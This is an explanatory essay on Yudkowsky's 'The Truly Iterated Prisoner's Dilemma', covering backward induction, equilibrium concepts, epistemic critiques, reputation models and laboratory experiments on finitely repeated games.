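# Yudkowsky's "The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma": should rational agents defect for a hundred rounds?

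## The post and the argument for defecting a hundred times

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. On 4 September 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and a researcher in AI safety, returned to the hundred-round game in *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias. His players were humanity and a paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that values only the number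 of paperclips. Yudkowsky doubted the firm answer of classical game theorists, who hold that two players who know exactly how many rounds they face should defect in every one. They reach this answer by backward induction, working out the last round first, then the round before it, and so on to the first.

### One round

In the usual story, the police hold two confederates in separate cells, each already facing a year in prison. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by testifying. Testifying takes one year off the witness's own sentence and adds two to the confederate's. If both keep silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three.

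Game theorists call the four payoffs, from best to worst, the temptation T (for defecting alone), the reward R (for mutual cooperation), the punishment P (for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff S (for cooperating alone). Any game in which both players rank them T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the units.

A prisoner who testifies serves no years instead of one if the confederate keeps silent, and two years instead of three if the confederate also testifies. Testifying saves a year in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates silence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, and the argument would work even for a prisoner who had no idea who was in the other cell.

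Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A prisoner who stays silent while the other testifies serves three years instead of two. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could get a shorter sentence by testifying.

### An opponent with no claim on anyone's sympathy

Many people who hear this story still want to keep silent. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), published the day before the hundred-round post, Yudkowsky attributed this to the story, which asks listeners to pretend they are wholly selfish. He did not think an ordinary human being could do that. Someone who cares about the confederate's three years in prison may sincerely prefer that both keep silent, and then the table of prison sentences doesn't show what that person wants.

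A prisoner does not have to care much about the confederate for the dilemma to disappear. Suppose the prisoner counts each year of the confederate's sentence as w years of their own. If the confederate keeps silent, silence counts as 1 + w years and testifying as 3w. If the confederate testifies, silence counts as 3 years and testifying as 2 + 2w. In both cases silence is better when w exceeds one half, so cooperation dominates.

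Yudkowsky wanted an opponent for whom w would be zero. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce substance S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which would rather turn it into paperclips. The two have never met before and never will again, and since the maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, humanity has nothing to offer it or threaten it with. Each side gets one chance to seize an extra share of substance S, but doing so destroys some of it.

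| | Paperclip maximizer cooperates | Paperclip maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

By the arithmetic above, sympathy could change humanity's choice only if humanity valued a paperclip in another universe at more than half a billion lives. Yudkowsky said he chose the figures to make readers indignant. He also stipulated that the maximizer feels neither pleasure in paperclips nor pain at betrayal. Defecting against a cooperative maximizer therefore seems right as well as profitable. Yet both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

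Robin Hanson, the economist who blogged alongside Yudkowsky, was unpersuaded by the complaint. He replied in the comments that the entries in a payoff table are "supposed to sum up everything you care about", including concern for the other player, and that most textbooks get this right but students misunderstand it anyway. Yudkowsky answered that this was exactly his point. The standard illustration shows beginners money or years in prison, and he argued that telling them the numbers stand for everything they value works about as well as telling a jury to ignore hindsight. Hanson granted that the paperclip example made the matter clearer but said he would still open an introductory course with the prisoner example because it is simpler.

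On the theory the two of them agree, and nothing in the mathematics turns on the choice of story. The story does matter to what a reader can say in reply. Anyone who wants humanity to cooperate with the maximizer must now find a reason in the number of human lives saved, since fellow feeling will not supply one. In a postscript to the book version of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* Yudkowsky insisted on this order of business: first get rid of the sense that mutual cooperation is nice in itself, and only then ask whether rational agents can achieve it. (He believes that they sometimes can, when each cooperates only if it expects the other to.)

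### A hundred rounds

In the sequel, the same two players play exactly 100 rounds. The payoffs in each round match the table above, but with millions of lives instead of billions. If both players cooperate, the payoffs are 2 million lives and 2 paperclips. If both defect, they are 1 million lives and 1 paperclip. If only one defects, that player gets 3 million lives or 3 paperclips and the other gets nothing.

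When the game is repeated, players can use strategies that respond to the other player's earlier moves. The best known is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s with two tournaments between computer programs. Tit for Tat won the first, then won the second even though all the entrants had seen the first tournament's results. Its reputation has slipped a little since; when researchers restaged the contest in the mid-2000s, it came fourteenth out of fifty. Yudkowsky still called it the king of the iterated game in 2008, when he pointed out that by classical standards it is irrational whenever the players know which round is the last.

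The totals show why.

| Humanity's play | Paperclipper's play | Lives saved | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 200 million | 200 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 100 million | 100 |
| Defects only in round 100 | Tit for Tat | 201 million | 198 |
| Always defects | Tit for Tat | 102 million | 99 |

Against Tit for Tat, defecting from the start gains humanity a million lives in round one, compared with mutual cooperation, but then loses a million in nearly every later round. Defecting only in the last round saves 201 million lives instead of 200 million, and the Paperclipper (Yudkowsky's other name for the maximizer) has no round left in which to retaliate.

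But the Paperclipper can do the same calculation. Suppose both sides play Tit for Tat until the last n rounds, then defect regardless of what the other does. Humanity saves (200 − n) million lives, and the Paperclipper gets 200 − n paperclips. If humanity starts defecting one round sooner, it saves (201 − n) million lives, while the Paperclipper gets only 198 − n paperclips. If the Paperclipper then also starts one round sooner, both totals become 199 − n, one lower than at the start. A hundred such steps take both totals from 200 down to 100. Game theorists call this spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones unraveling.

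Two classical game theorists would see before the first move that the reasoning leads both of them to defect in every round. In round 100, Yudkowsky wrote, there is no future in which to punish or reward anyone, so the game is a single Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. In round 99, both know they will defect in round 100 regardless, so only the current payoff is at stake and both defect again. At round 98 he broke off and asked his readers whether they truly believed that this was the rational way for humanity and the Paperclipper to spend a hundred rounds.

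### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky needed only a few lines for the argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. In the last round, defecting pays each player more than cooperating, whatever the other does and whatever has happened before.
2. The horizon, meaning the number of rounds, is common knowledge: both players know that it is 100, both know that both know it, and so on without end.
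3. Each player maximizes its own total payoff.
4. Both players are rational and this too is common knowledge. It remains so at every point the game could reach, including those that only a surprising move could have led to.

In round 100, each side knows that it is the last round and cares only about its own total, so each defects. In round 99, humanity also needs to know that the Paperclipper will be rational in round 100. In round 98, humanity needs to know that the Paperclipper will defect in round 99, so it must know that the Paperclipper knows that humanity will be rational in round 100. Each step back adds a layer of knowledge, and by round one there are ninety-nine layers. This is why the argument requires *common* knowledge, while the one-round argument required no knowledge of the other player.

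The argument needs the words about surprising moves because the induction must cover every situation the players could face in round 100, including the one after ninety-nine rounds of unbroken cooperation. Two players who satisfied the premises would never get there, but each must still be certain that if they did, the other would then defect for the first time. Much of the dispute over backward induction is about that certainty.

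### Two conclusions

Backward induction shows that the hundred-round game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players' strategies are to defect in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that would remain a Nash equilibrium from any point the game could reach. Reinhard Selten defended the concept in 1975 as a way to rule out Nash equilibria that include foolish plans for situations that never arise. People often confuse the result about subgame-perfect equilibrium with a separate one about Nash equilibria.

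Tit for Tat fails this test because a player facing it gains by defecting in round 100. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) makes this point for a hundred-round game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round. It adds that before the last round each player has already accumulated 99 × 3 = 297, nearly three times the total payoff from the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Yudkowsky's game the corresponding totals are 198 million lives and 100 million. Players therefore do much worse under the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but this alone does not refute the argument, whose defenders never said that the players would like the result.

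Plain Nash equilibrium allows more strategies. A player might plan to defect throughout, but to cooperate from then on if it ever found that it had cooperated twice. The plan is silly, but it doesn't lower the player's score against an opponent who always defects, because the player never does cooperate twice. The two strategies together therefore form a Nash equilibrium. Still, the players never actually cooperate in any Nash equilibrium, and the proof is short.

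Suppose that some Nash equilibrium did lead to cooperation. There would then be a last round in which either side might cooperate with probability above zero. Say that it is round 60 and that humanity is the side that might cooperate. Both sides are then certain to defect from round 61 onwards, and humanity gets 1 million lives a round. Now suppose that humanity defects in round 60 and every later round instead. Defecting in round 60 gets it a million more lives than cooperating would, whatever the Paperclipper does (3 million instead of 2 million, or 1 million instead of 0). The Paperclipper can't reduce what humanity gets in later rounds, because humanity is sure of at least 1 million lives a round by defecting, and it would have got only 1 million anyway. Humanity therefore does better by switching, so the strategies were not a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for any other round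 and for the other side.

This proof doesn't depend on what the players would believe after a surprise, so a critic who refutes the premise about surprising moves has answered the subgame-perfect argument but not this one. It works because a player who defects can't be punished with anything worse than mutual defection, which means no threat can sustain cooperation in the last round where it occurs. The proof does assume that each side's strategy is a best reply to the strategy the other is actually playing. Rational players who guessed wrongly about each other would not satisfy that condition.

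Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, noted that cooperation succeeded in the best known of Axelrod's simulations of evolving strategies because the allowed strategies were restricted. Under those restrictions, the game had a continuum of cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the finite game's actual equilibria. In these, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it out of existence.

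### When nobody knows which round is the last

The argument so far depends on both players knowing which round is last. Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability p, and that the Paperclipper plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until anyone defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If humanity always cooperates, it saves an expected 2/(1 − p) million lives. If it always defects, it saves 3 million in the first round and 1 million in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p) million. Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a Northwestern University course handout, derives the same threshold for grim trigger and for Tit for Tat, using nearly the same mathematics but with a discount on future payoffs instead of a chance that the game ends.

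If p is 0.99, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, constant cooperation is then worth 200 million lives and constant defection 102 million, the same totals as over exactly 100 rounds. Humanity loses only the option worth 201 million, which was to cooperate until the last round and then defect, because it can no longer tell which round is the last. The argument for defecting in every round starts from the extra million lives that this option offered.

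John Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length in his comments on a draft of Flood's write-up of the 1950 experiment. He observed that grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy when the length is indefinite. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) describes an uncountable infinity of equilibria that allow cooperation in such games. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so rational players can cooperate when the length is unknown but don't have to.

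The induction can still go through when the players are unsure of the exact number of rounds. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that they need only share knowledge of some upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years, so he and his customer can be sure that they will never do business more than 10¹² times. If they ever reached that last transaction they would cheat each other, so they would cheat in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The game with a fixed p has no such limit, since the chance of another round never falls to zero. Anyone who accepts the induction for humanity and the Paperclipper should explain why shopkeepers and customers continue to trade.

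### Yudkowsky's challenge

Most commenters on the hundred-round post wanted humanity to try cooperating. Many of them reasoned that the Paperclipper might not be perfectly rational, or might not be sure that humanity was, and that it was worth risking a million lives in round one for a chance of saving nearly a hundred million more. Yet the day before, a good number of readers had been content to defect in the single-round game. Yudkowsky replied that he did not accept defection as the inevitable rational answer in either game. He was interested in the inconsistency of people who accept it for one round and then look for excuses to avoid it over a hundred. He asked what would become of their excuse if both sides were superintelligences and neither saw a realistic chance that the other was stupid.

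The charge is fair against anyone who grants all four premises, since for them a hundred rounds are just one round repeated. But some commenters had a better answer than Yudkowsky allowed. Defection dominates in a single round, so a player can choose it without any opinion about the opponent, but no strategy dominates over a hundred rounds. Constant defection is the best reply to constant defection, but against Tit for Tat it saves 102 million lives when 201 million could be saved. A player therefore needs some view of what the other will do, and the classical argument gets that view from common knowledge of rationality. Someone can consistently accept dominance and reject common knowledge, but they still have to say what two superintelligences would believe about each other instead.

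## Which premises can be doubted

Paul Gowder, a commenter on the hundred-round post, told Yudkowsky that a "HUGE literature" already questioned whether defecting in such games is rational, and gave him a reading list. Much of that literature concerns the fourth premise, that common knowledge of rationality survives any surprise. Other economists have tried to explain cooperation by weakening the assumption that players are certain about each other, maximize exactly, or share knowledge of the number of rounds.

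### Rationality after a surprise

If the premises hold, the Paperclipper never cooperates in round one. If it does cooperate, humanity has to decide what to expect in round two. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* treats this as a critical point for the whole argument. The Paperclipper may have slipped, it may be irrational, it may be rational but doubt that humanity is, or it may be inviting humanity to cooperate. A slip would give humanity no reason to stop expecting constant defection, but after a second and third round of cooperation, a slip is hard to believe.

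Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden based an objection on this in 1989, in a paper that *Evolutionary games on graphs* cites for the name "backward induction paradox". The players may begin with a common belief in each other's rationality, but events can overturn that belief. The Paperclipper can see that cooperating in round one would upset humanity's beliefs about it. It therefore can't infer that humanity would respond with ninety-nine rounds of defection, because that forecast relied on those beliefs. The Paperclipper may still choose to defect, but Pettit and Sugden argue that the induction no longer proves it must.

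Cristina Bicchieri argued in the same year that the assumptions are self-defeating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of this line of thought, a player can make the other doubt its rationality by behaving irrationally. If humanity can deduce that a strange opening would lead a rational Paperclipper to cooperate for most of the game, it should open that way. The assumptions then imply both that humanity should always defect and that it would do better not to. A defender can reply that a Paperclipper that saw through the ploy would learn nothing from it. But then the ploy would fail and a rational player would not try it, so the Paperclipper would be surprised to see it tried after all.

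Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, made the more modest claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone left the predicted path. He later judged that most of the field had accepted this claim.

The philosopher Sobel (1993) replied in *Backward-Induction Arguments* that the critics had read the premises in the indicative when they should have read them in the subjunctive. In the indicative, if the Paperclipper has cooperated, then something humanity believed was false, and the premises don't determine which belief. In the subjunctive, if the Paperclipper were to cooperate, it would still be rational in every later round, and humanity would still know it. Similarly, suppose a chess player is certain that her opponent won't give away his queen. If he does, she may doubt that he is thinking clearly. But if she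 only considers what she would do if he gave it away, she can assume he is as skilled as ever, plan to take the queen and expect strong play afterwards.

The induction is valid on the subjunctive reading, because the premise then includes the certainty that the critics found missing. This makes the premise very strong, and Sobel stressed that its implications for ordinary, imperfect players are limited.

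Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that in a game of perfect information, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome, while Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. Other papers found the assumption of common knowledge of rationality itself inconsistent in games with successive moves. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul tried to sort out these apparently contradictory results in their survey, *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, built a model in which both Aumann and Stalnaker are right. Both take a rational player to be one who would act rationally at any point in the game if play reached it. Aumann judges that hypothetical move by what the player believes now, and Stalnaker by what the player would believe on reaching that point. They disagree about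 whether a player's beliefs about an opponent should stay fixed after a surprising move.

Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that backward induction in Aumann's framework requires less than full common knowledge of rationality. Each player must know that the players are rational at later decision points, but not at earlier ones. Humanity may therefore treat the Paperclipper's first move as a mistake, provided it is certain that no more mistakes will follow. This is coherent, but it means humanity can't learn anything from experience.

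Aumann's theorem is about games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Strictly, it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's game, because humanity and the Paperclipper choose simultaneously in each round. It does apply to a version where humanity always moves first and the Paperclipper sees that move before replying, and backward induction recommends constant defection there too.

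Stuart (1997), in *Common belief of rationality in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, addressed the question for the simultaneous game, and Cao (2021), in *An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out what happens when players hold only some of the layers of belief. Cao's players have a "strong belief" in each other's rationality, which means they keep the belief as long as a rational player could have made the moves they have seen. At the second order, a player also believes, whenever the observed moves allow, that its opponent has such a strong belief, and so on for higher orders. If the model allows a rich enough range of beliefs, rational players with m − 1 orders of strong belief always defect in the last m rounds, and any pattern of play is possible before that. Over a hundred rounds, players with nine orders would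 defect from round 91 onwards, and defection in round one is certain only if they have all ninety-nine.

This is a better defence of the classical answer than one that holds beliefs fixed, because Cao's players revise their beliefs. If the Paperclipper cooperates in round one and humanity holds all ninety-nine orders, humanity must conclude that the Paperclipper is rational, holds ninety-eight, and will defect from round two. But this explanation credits the Paperclipper with the most sophisticated reasoning the evidence allows, and strong belief requires humanity to be certain of it. Anyone reasoning in the ordinary way would give some weight to the possibility that the Paperclipper was playing Tit for Tat.

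Several commenters thought they recognized the puzzle of the unexpected hanging. A judge tells a prisoner that the hangman will come next week, on a day when the prisoner doesn't expect him. The prisoner reasons that the hangman can't wait until the last day, because by then the prisoner would expect him. He then rules out the day before in the same way, and so on back to the first. He concludes that the hangman will never come, so he is surprised when the hangman comes on Wednesday.

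The prisoner's argument in the surprise hanging paradox has the same weak point as the argument for constant defection. On the last day, the prisoner would have to keep trusting a judge whose announcement now looked impossible. In round 100, humanity would have to keep believing that the Paperclipper was rational after it had cooperated ninety-nine times. But the prisoner's conclusion defeats itself, because his belief that nobody will come lets the hangman surprise him, whereas if both players expect constant defection, both defect and their expectations prove correct. The comparison therefore gives a reason to doubt the defection argument's conclusions about play after unexpected cooperation, but no reason to think such cooperation will occur.

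### Certainty about the opponent

In *Seq Rerun The Truly Iterated Prisoners Dilemma*, a later discussion of the post, one reader refused to assume that the other player is a perfect rationalist who assumes that you are a perfect rationalist, and so on. To find how much doubt would change the answer, suppose the Paperclipper plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Humanity chooses between the same two strategies and saves the following numbers of lives.

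| Humanity's play | Paperclipper plays grim trigger | Paperclipper always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 200 million | 99 million |
| Always defects | 102 million | 100 million |

Grim trigger saves more lives on average if 200q + 99(1 − q) > 102q + 100(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1/99, or about 1 percent. With N rounds the threshold is 1/(N − 1), which falls as the game gets longer.

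Humanity would still do better than grim trigger by playing it for ninety-nine rounds and then defecting in round 100 whatever had happened. That saves 201 million lives against grim trigger and the same 99 million against constant defection. But a Paperclipper that could work this out would also defect in round 100, so it would no longer be playing grim trigger, and the unraveling would begin again. The calculation is sound as a bet on an opponent with a fixed program, but a rational opponent who knows that humanity is making such a bet is a harder problem.

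In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) solved a version of this game. In Yudkowsky's terms, humanity thinks there is a small probability δ that the Paperclipper can play only Tit for Tat. Otherwise, the Paperclipper is rational and can play any strategy. Both sides know the number of rounds and update their beliefs by the rules of probability as they play.

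A rational Paperclipper now has a reason to imitate Tit for Tat. If it makes a move that Tit for Tat would not make, humanity knows that it is rational, and both defect for the rest of the game. As long as it imitates Tit for Tat, humanity has a reason to cooperate. If n rounds remain after a cooperative round, humanity can cooperate until the Paperclipper defects, then defect for the rest of the game. On average, this plan saves at least (δn − 1) million more lives than mutual defection.

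How long the Paperclipper keeps up its imitation depends on its own payoffs, measured here in paperclips above what mutual defection would bring. If it defects against a cooperating humanity, it gains at most 2 in that round and nothing in later rounds. If it keeps up the imitation with n rounds left, it can expect at least δ(n − 2) − 6, even on pessimistic assumptions. Imitation is therefore better whenever more than 2 + 8/δ rounds remain.

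Kreps and colleagues derived from this a limit on the number of rounds in which either side defects, which depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. They also considered only equilibria where neither side could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, neither side in these equilibria defects while more than 3 + 8/δ rounds remain. If δ is 10 percent, that is 83 rounds, so the result guarantees cooperation in the first 17 rounds of a hundred, or the first 917 of a thousand.

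At a δ of 1 percent the formula gives 803 rounds, so it guarantees no cooperation in a game of a hundred. It does so only if δ is above about 8 percent, well above the 1 percent used in the simpler sum. But the bound is loose. If humanity were certain of facing Tit for Tat, it should defect only in round 100, yet the formula wouldn't rule out defection in the last eleven rounds. Kreps and colleagues pointed out the same looseness with slightly different payoffs. Smaller doubts may well produce cooperation, though their theorem doesn't guarantee it.

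Cooperation can be rational even when humanity knows that the Paperclipper is rational. In an extension of the model, the Paperclipper isn't sure that humanity knows, so it plays Tit for Tat in the hope of deceiving humanity, and humanity pretends to be fooled because it does better that way. The same thing happens if the Paperclipper knows that humanity knows, but humanity isn't sure that it does. Kreps and colleagues observed that one could keep adding such layers forever. As long as the Paperclipper's rationality is not common knowledge, cooperating until near the end can be rational, given enough rounds.

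Whether the players cooperate depends heavily on what they suspect about each other. Suppose humanity suspects only that the Paperclipper might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while both sides know that humanity has the usual payoffs. Humanity will then defect in the last round, so even a Paperclipper with this preference will defect too, and the induction proceeds as before. If each side suspects the other of having this preference, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but the model also has equilibria in which they don't. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that suitable suspicions of irrationality can support any level of cooperation. Anyone who relies on the 1982 result should therefore explain why humanity would suspect a paperclip maximizer of playing Tit for Tat in particular.

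### Exact maximization and unlimited computation

Humanity gains only a million lives out of 201 million by defecting against Tit for Tat in round 100. The economist Roy Radner considered players who ignore gains that small. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy alone. Two Tit for Tat players are in such an equilibrium if the amount is a million lives for humanity and one paperclip for the Paperclipper. Each gives up just under half a percent of the best total it could get against Tit for Tat, and that share shrinks as the game gets longer.

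Half a percent seems negligible from the first round, but by round 100, 198 million people are already safe, and humanity is choosing between saving 2 million more and saving 3 million more. One commenter was happy for humanity to cooperate for ninety-nine rounds but begged it not to throw away a million lives in the last. Radner's approach suits the Paperclipper even less, because an agent that values only the number of paperclips would not ignore the loss of even one.

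In 1985 Abraham Neyman limited the players' computing power instead. Each side chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit for Tat needs only two states. A machine that cooperates with Tit for Tat for ninety-nine rounds and then defects needs a hundred. Tit for Tat cooperates in all of those rounds, so a machine that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same cooperative moves and never defect.

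No other sequence of moves saves more than 200 million lives against Tit for Tat, because an earlier defection provokes retaliation that loses at least as many lives as the defection gained. So if neither machine may have more than ninety-nine states, Tit for Tat is a best reply to itself, and the unraveling can't begin. John Nash had suggested a looser version of this explanation in his comments on the 1950 experiment, where he doubted people could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

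A superintelligence would not lose count of a hundred rounds, since even a person can keep track of them with pencil and paper. The idea that players lose count has some appeal only as an account of human players.

### Common knowledge of the horizon

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that very little uncertainty about the length of the game can be enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. His players always know the number of rounds, T, to within one. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and in that case each knows that the other knows, and so on for εT layers. If ε were 5 percent and T were 100, they would have a 95 percent chance of knowing the length exactly, and that knowledge would be shared to a depth of five layers. Long enough games of this kind have equilibria with near-constant cooperation. They also have equilibria close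 to any other feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

Such a slight doubt matters because the argument for defecting throughout needs a limit that both players accept and know each other to accept. Given such a limit, both would defect in the last round, and by Kavka's argument about shopkeepers they would also defect in every earlier round. Now suppose humanity knows that there will be 100 rounds but thinks the Paperclipper may be allowing for 101. A Paperclipper that allowed for 101 might in turn think that humanity was allowing for 102, and so on. Each suspicion is off by only one round, but the chain never reaches a limit that both players know they share.

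Common knowledge of the number of rounds is probably the easiest premise to secure, because a referee can announce the number in front of both players. Someone who invokes Neyman to justify cooperation has changed the problem slightly, although the changed version may well be more realistic in practice.

### The straw-man charge

One commenter thought Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because almost twenty years earlier the commenter's undergraduate professor had taught that trying Tit for Tat can be worth the risk over enough rounds, even when both players know when the game will end. Another commenter remembered an introductory microeconomics course that treated Tit for Tat just as Yudkowsky had. A third referred doubters to the first chapter of Binmore's textbook *Playing for Real*.

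Textbooks do teach the result. Eric Rasmusen's chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* introduces it with a chain store that faces a series of competitors, one market at a time. By backward induction, the store has no reason to fight any of them to protect its reputation. Rasmusen then compares this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. So Yudkowsky reported the classical result accurately. A milder complaint is that he left out how economists had responded to it. Kreps and colleagues had called it "disturbing" twenty-six years before his post, and had shown one way around it.

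That does not settle his question about two superintelligences, neither of which sees a realistic chance that the other is stupid. Both know how many rounds there are, and the Paperclipper at least will not pass up a paperclip. It is still unclear what they believe about each other. In the extended model of Kreps and colleagues, both players are rational and both know it, but they still cooperate because one of them is unsure what the other knows about its knowledge. Seeing no realistic chance that the other is stupid therefore falls short of common knowledge of rationality. But two minds that understood each other very well might have too little doubt to sustain cooperation within a hundred rounds.

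Even when these models permit cooperation, most do not require it. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium when the players tolerate small losses, are limited automata, or are slightly unsure how many rounds there will be, because a player who expects defection still has no reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all three approaches that relax rationality or common knowledge have many highly uncooperative equilibria. It also calls it unfortunate that they attribute cooperation to deficiencies of knowledge or ability rather than to some additional capacity, as one might have hoped.

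## How people and AI models play when they know the last round

In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, play a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma. Flood reported in 1952 that Alchian had cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. They cooperated together in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. As in Yudkowsky's game, the players faced a hundred rounds and played them once, with no earlier games to learn from. But a single pair shows little more than that two clever people did not follow the backward-induction argument. Later economists mostly chose shorter games and had people play them repeatedly with new partners, to see whether they learned to defect sooner with experience.

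### Two experiments that disagreed

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 games of ten rounds each. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that players increasingly cooperated until one of them defected, after which both defected for the rest of the game. This pattern fitted 17.8 percent of the first five games and 95.6 percent of the last five. The round in which players intended to defect first also came earlier, moving from an average of 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, which looks like unraveling.

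James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) found the opposite. Their subjects played 20 games of ten rounds, and with practice the average first defection moved from before round two to after round five. In one version, each subject had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played Tit for Tat, and cooperation was higher than in the ordinary version. This is consistent with the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which people cooperate because of what they suspect about the opponent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of facing the computer made no detectable difference.

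The findings may conflict partly because of how they were measured. Selten and Stoecker often had to infer a player's intention from written comments, and the players for whom they could do this changed from game to game. Embrey and colleagues point out that the average might therefore have fallen because different players were counted. Each team also used only one payoff table and one horizon.

### Learning to cooperate, then learning to stop

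Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's, in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. As subjects gained experience, average cooperation rose in every game longer than eight rounds and fell in every game shorter than eight. Because the earlier experiments differed in many ways besides length, they then ran their own with students at New York University.

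In each round of the new experiment, mutual cooperation paid each student 51 points and mutual defection 39. Under the "easy" payoffs, a lone defector got 63 points and a lone cooperator 22. Under the "difficult" payoffs, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5, so defection was more tempting and a student who cooperated with a defector lost more. Each student played 20 or 30 games, with a new random partner each time. All of a student's games had the same length, either four or eight rounds, and the student knew this in advance.

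The table compares first-round cooperation with the break-even probability. If the partner plays either grim trigger or always defect, this is the probability of grim trigger at which a player would earn the same from either strategy.

| Payoffs and horizon | Break-even probability | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
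|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round. This is nearly right for the last round but badly wrong for the first, where cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs and the number of rounds.

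Embrey and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two middle rows, the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, would have the same break-even probability. First-round cooperation rates in the two games were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Many researchers had assumed instead that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds, which should have produced more first-round cooperation in the eight-round game. I would treat the result cautiously, because the later games show a twelve-point gap in the direction the older explanation predicts, and three sessions per treatment could easily miss a moderate effect.

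In Yudkowsky's game the break-even probability is about 1 percent, far below any in the table. If the pattern extends that far, nearly everyone would probably cooperate in round one, but going from eight rounds to a hundred is a large extrapolation.

The same researchers used threshold strategies to explain how play changes with experience. A player with threshold m cooperates until round m, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects for the rest of the game. Constant defection has a threshold of 1, and grim trigger has a threshold beyond the last round.

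The best reply to a threshold strategy is to start defecting one round before it does. As in the unraveling of the hundred-round game, this gains humanity a million lives by exploiting the Paperclipper's last round of cooperation. Starting two rounds before loses that million again, because both players then defect in a round when humanity could have exploited a cooperator. So a player who has learned when opponents usually defect has a reason to start defecting one round before them, but no reason to defect from round one.

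Beginners mostly don't use a threshold strategy. They defect, try to restore cooperation, and defect again. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, fewer than half of the players' sequences of moves in the first game fitted a threshold strategy. In all but one treatment, more than three quarters did by the last game.

This accounts for the two conflicting results. A player might plan to cooperate for four rounds and then defect, but at first carry out the plan only 60 percent of the time. As she improves, her early defections disappear, so her average first defection comes later even though her plan is the same. This could be why the average first defection came later in Andreoni and Miller's results. Once people settle on thresholds, they begin to undercut each other, and the first defection moves earlier, as Selten and Stoecker reported.

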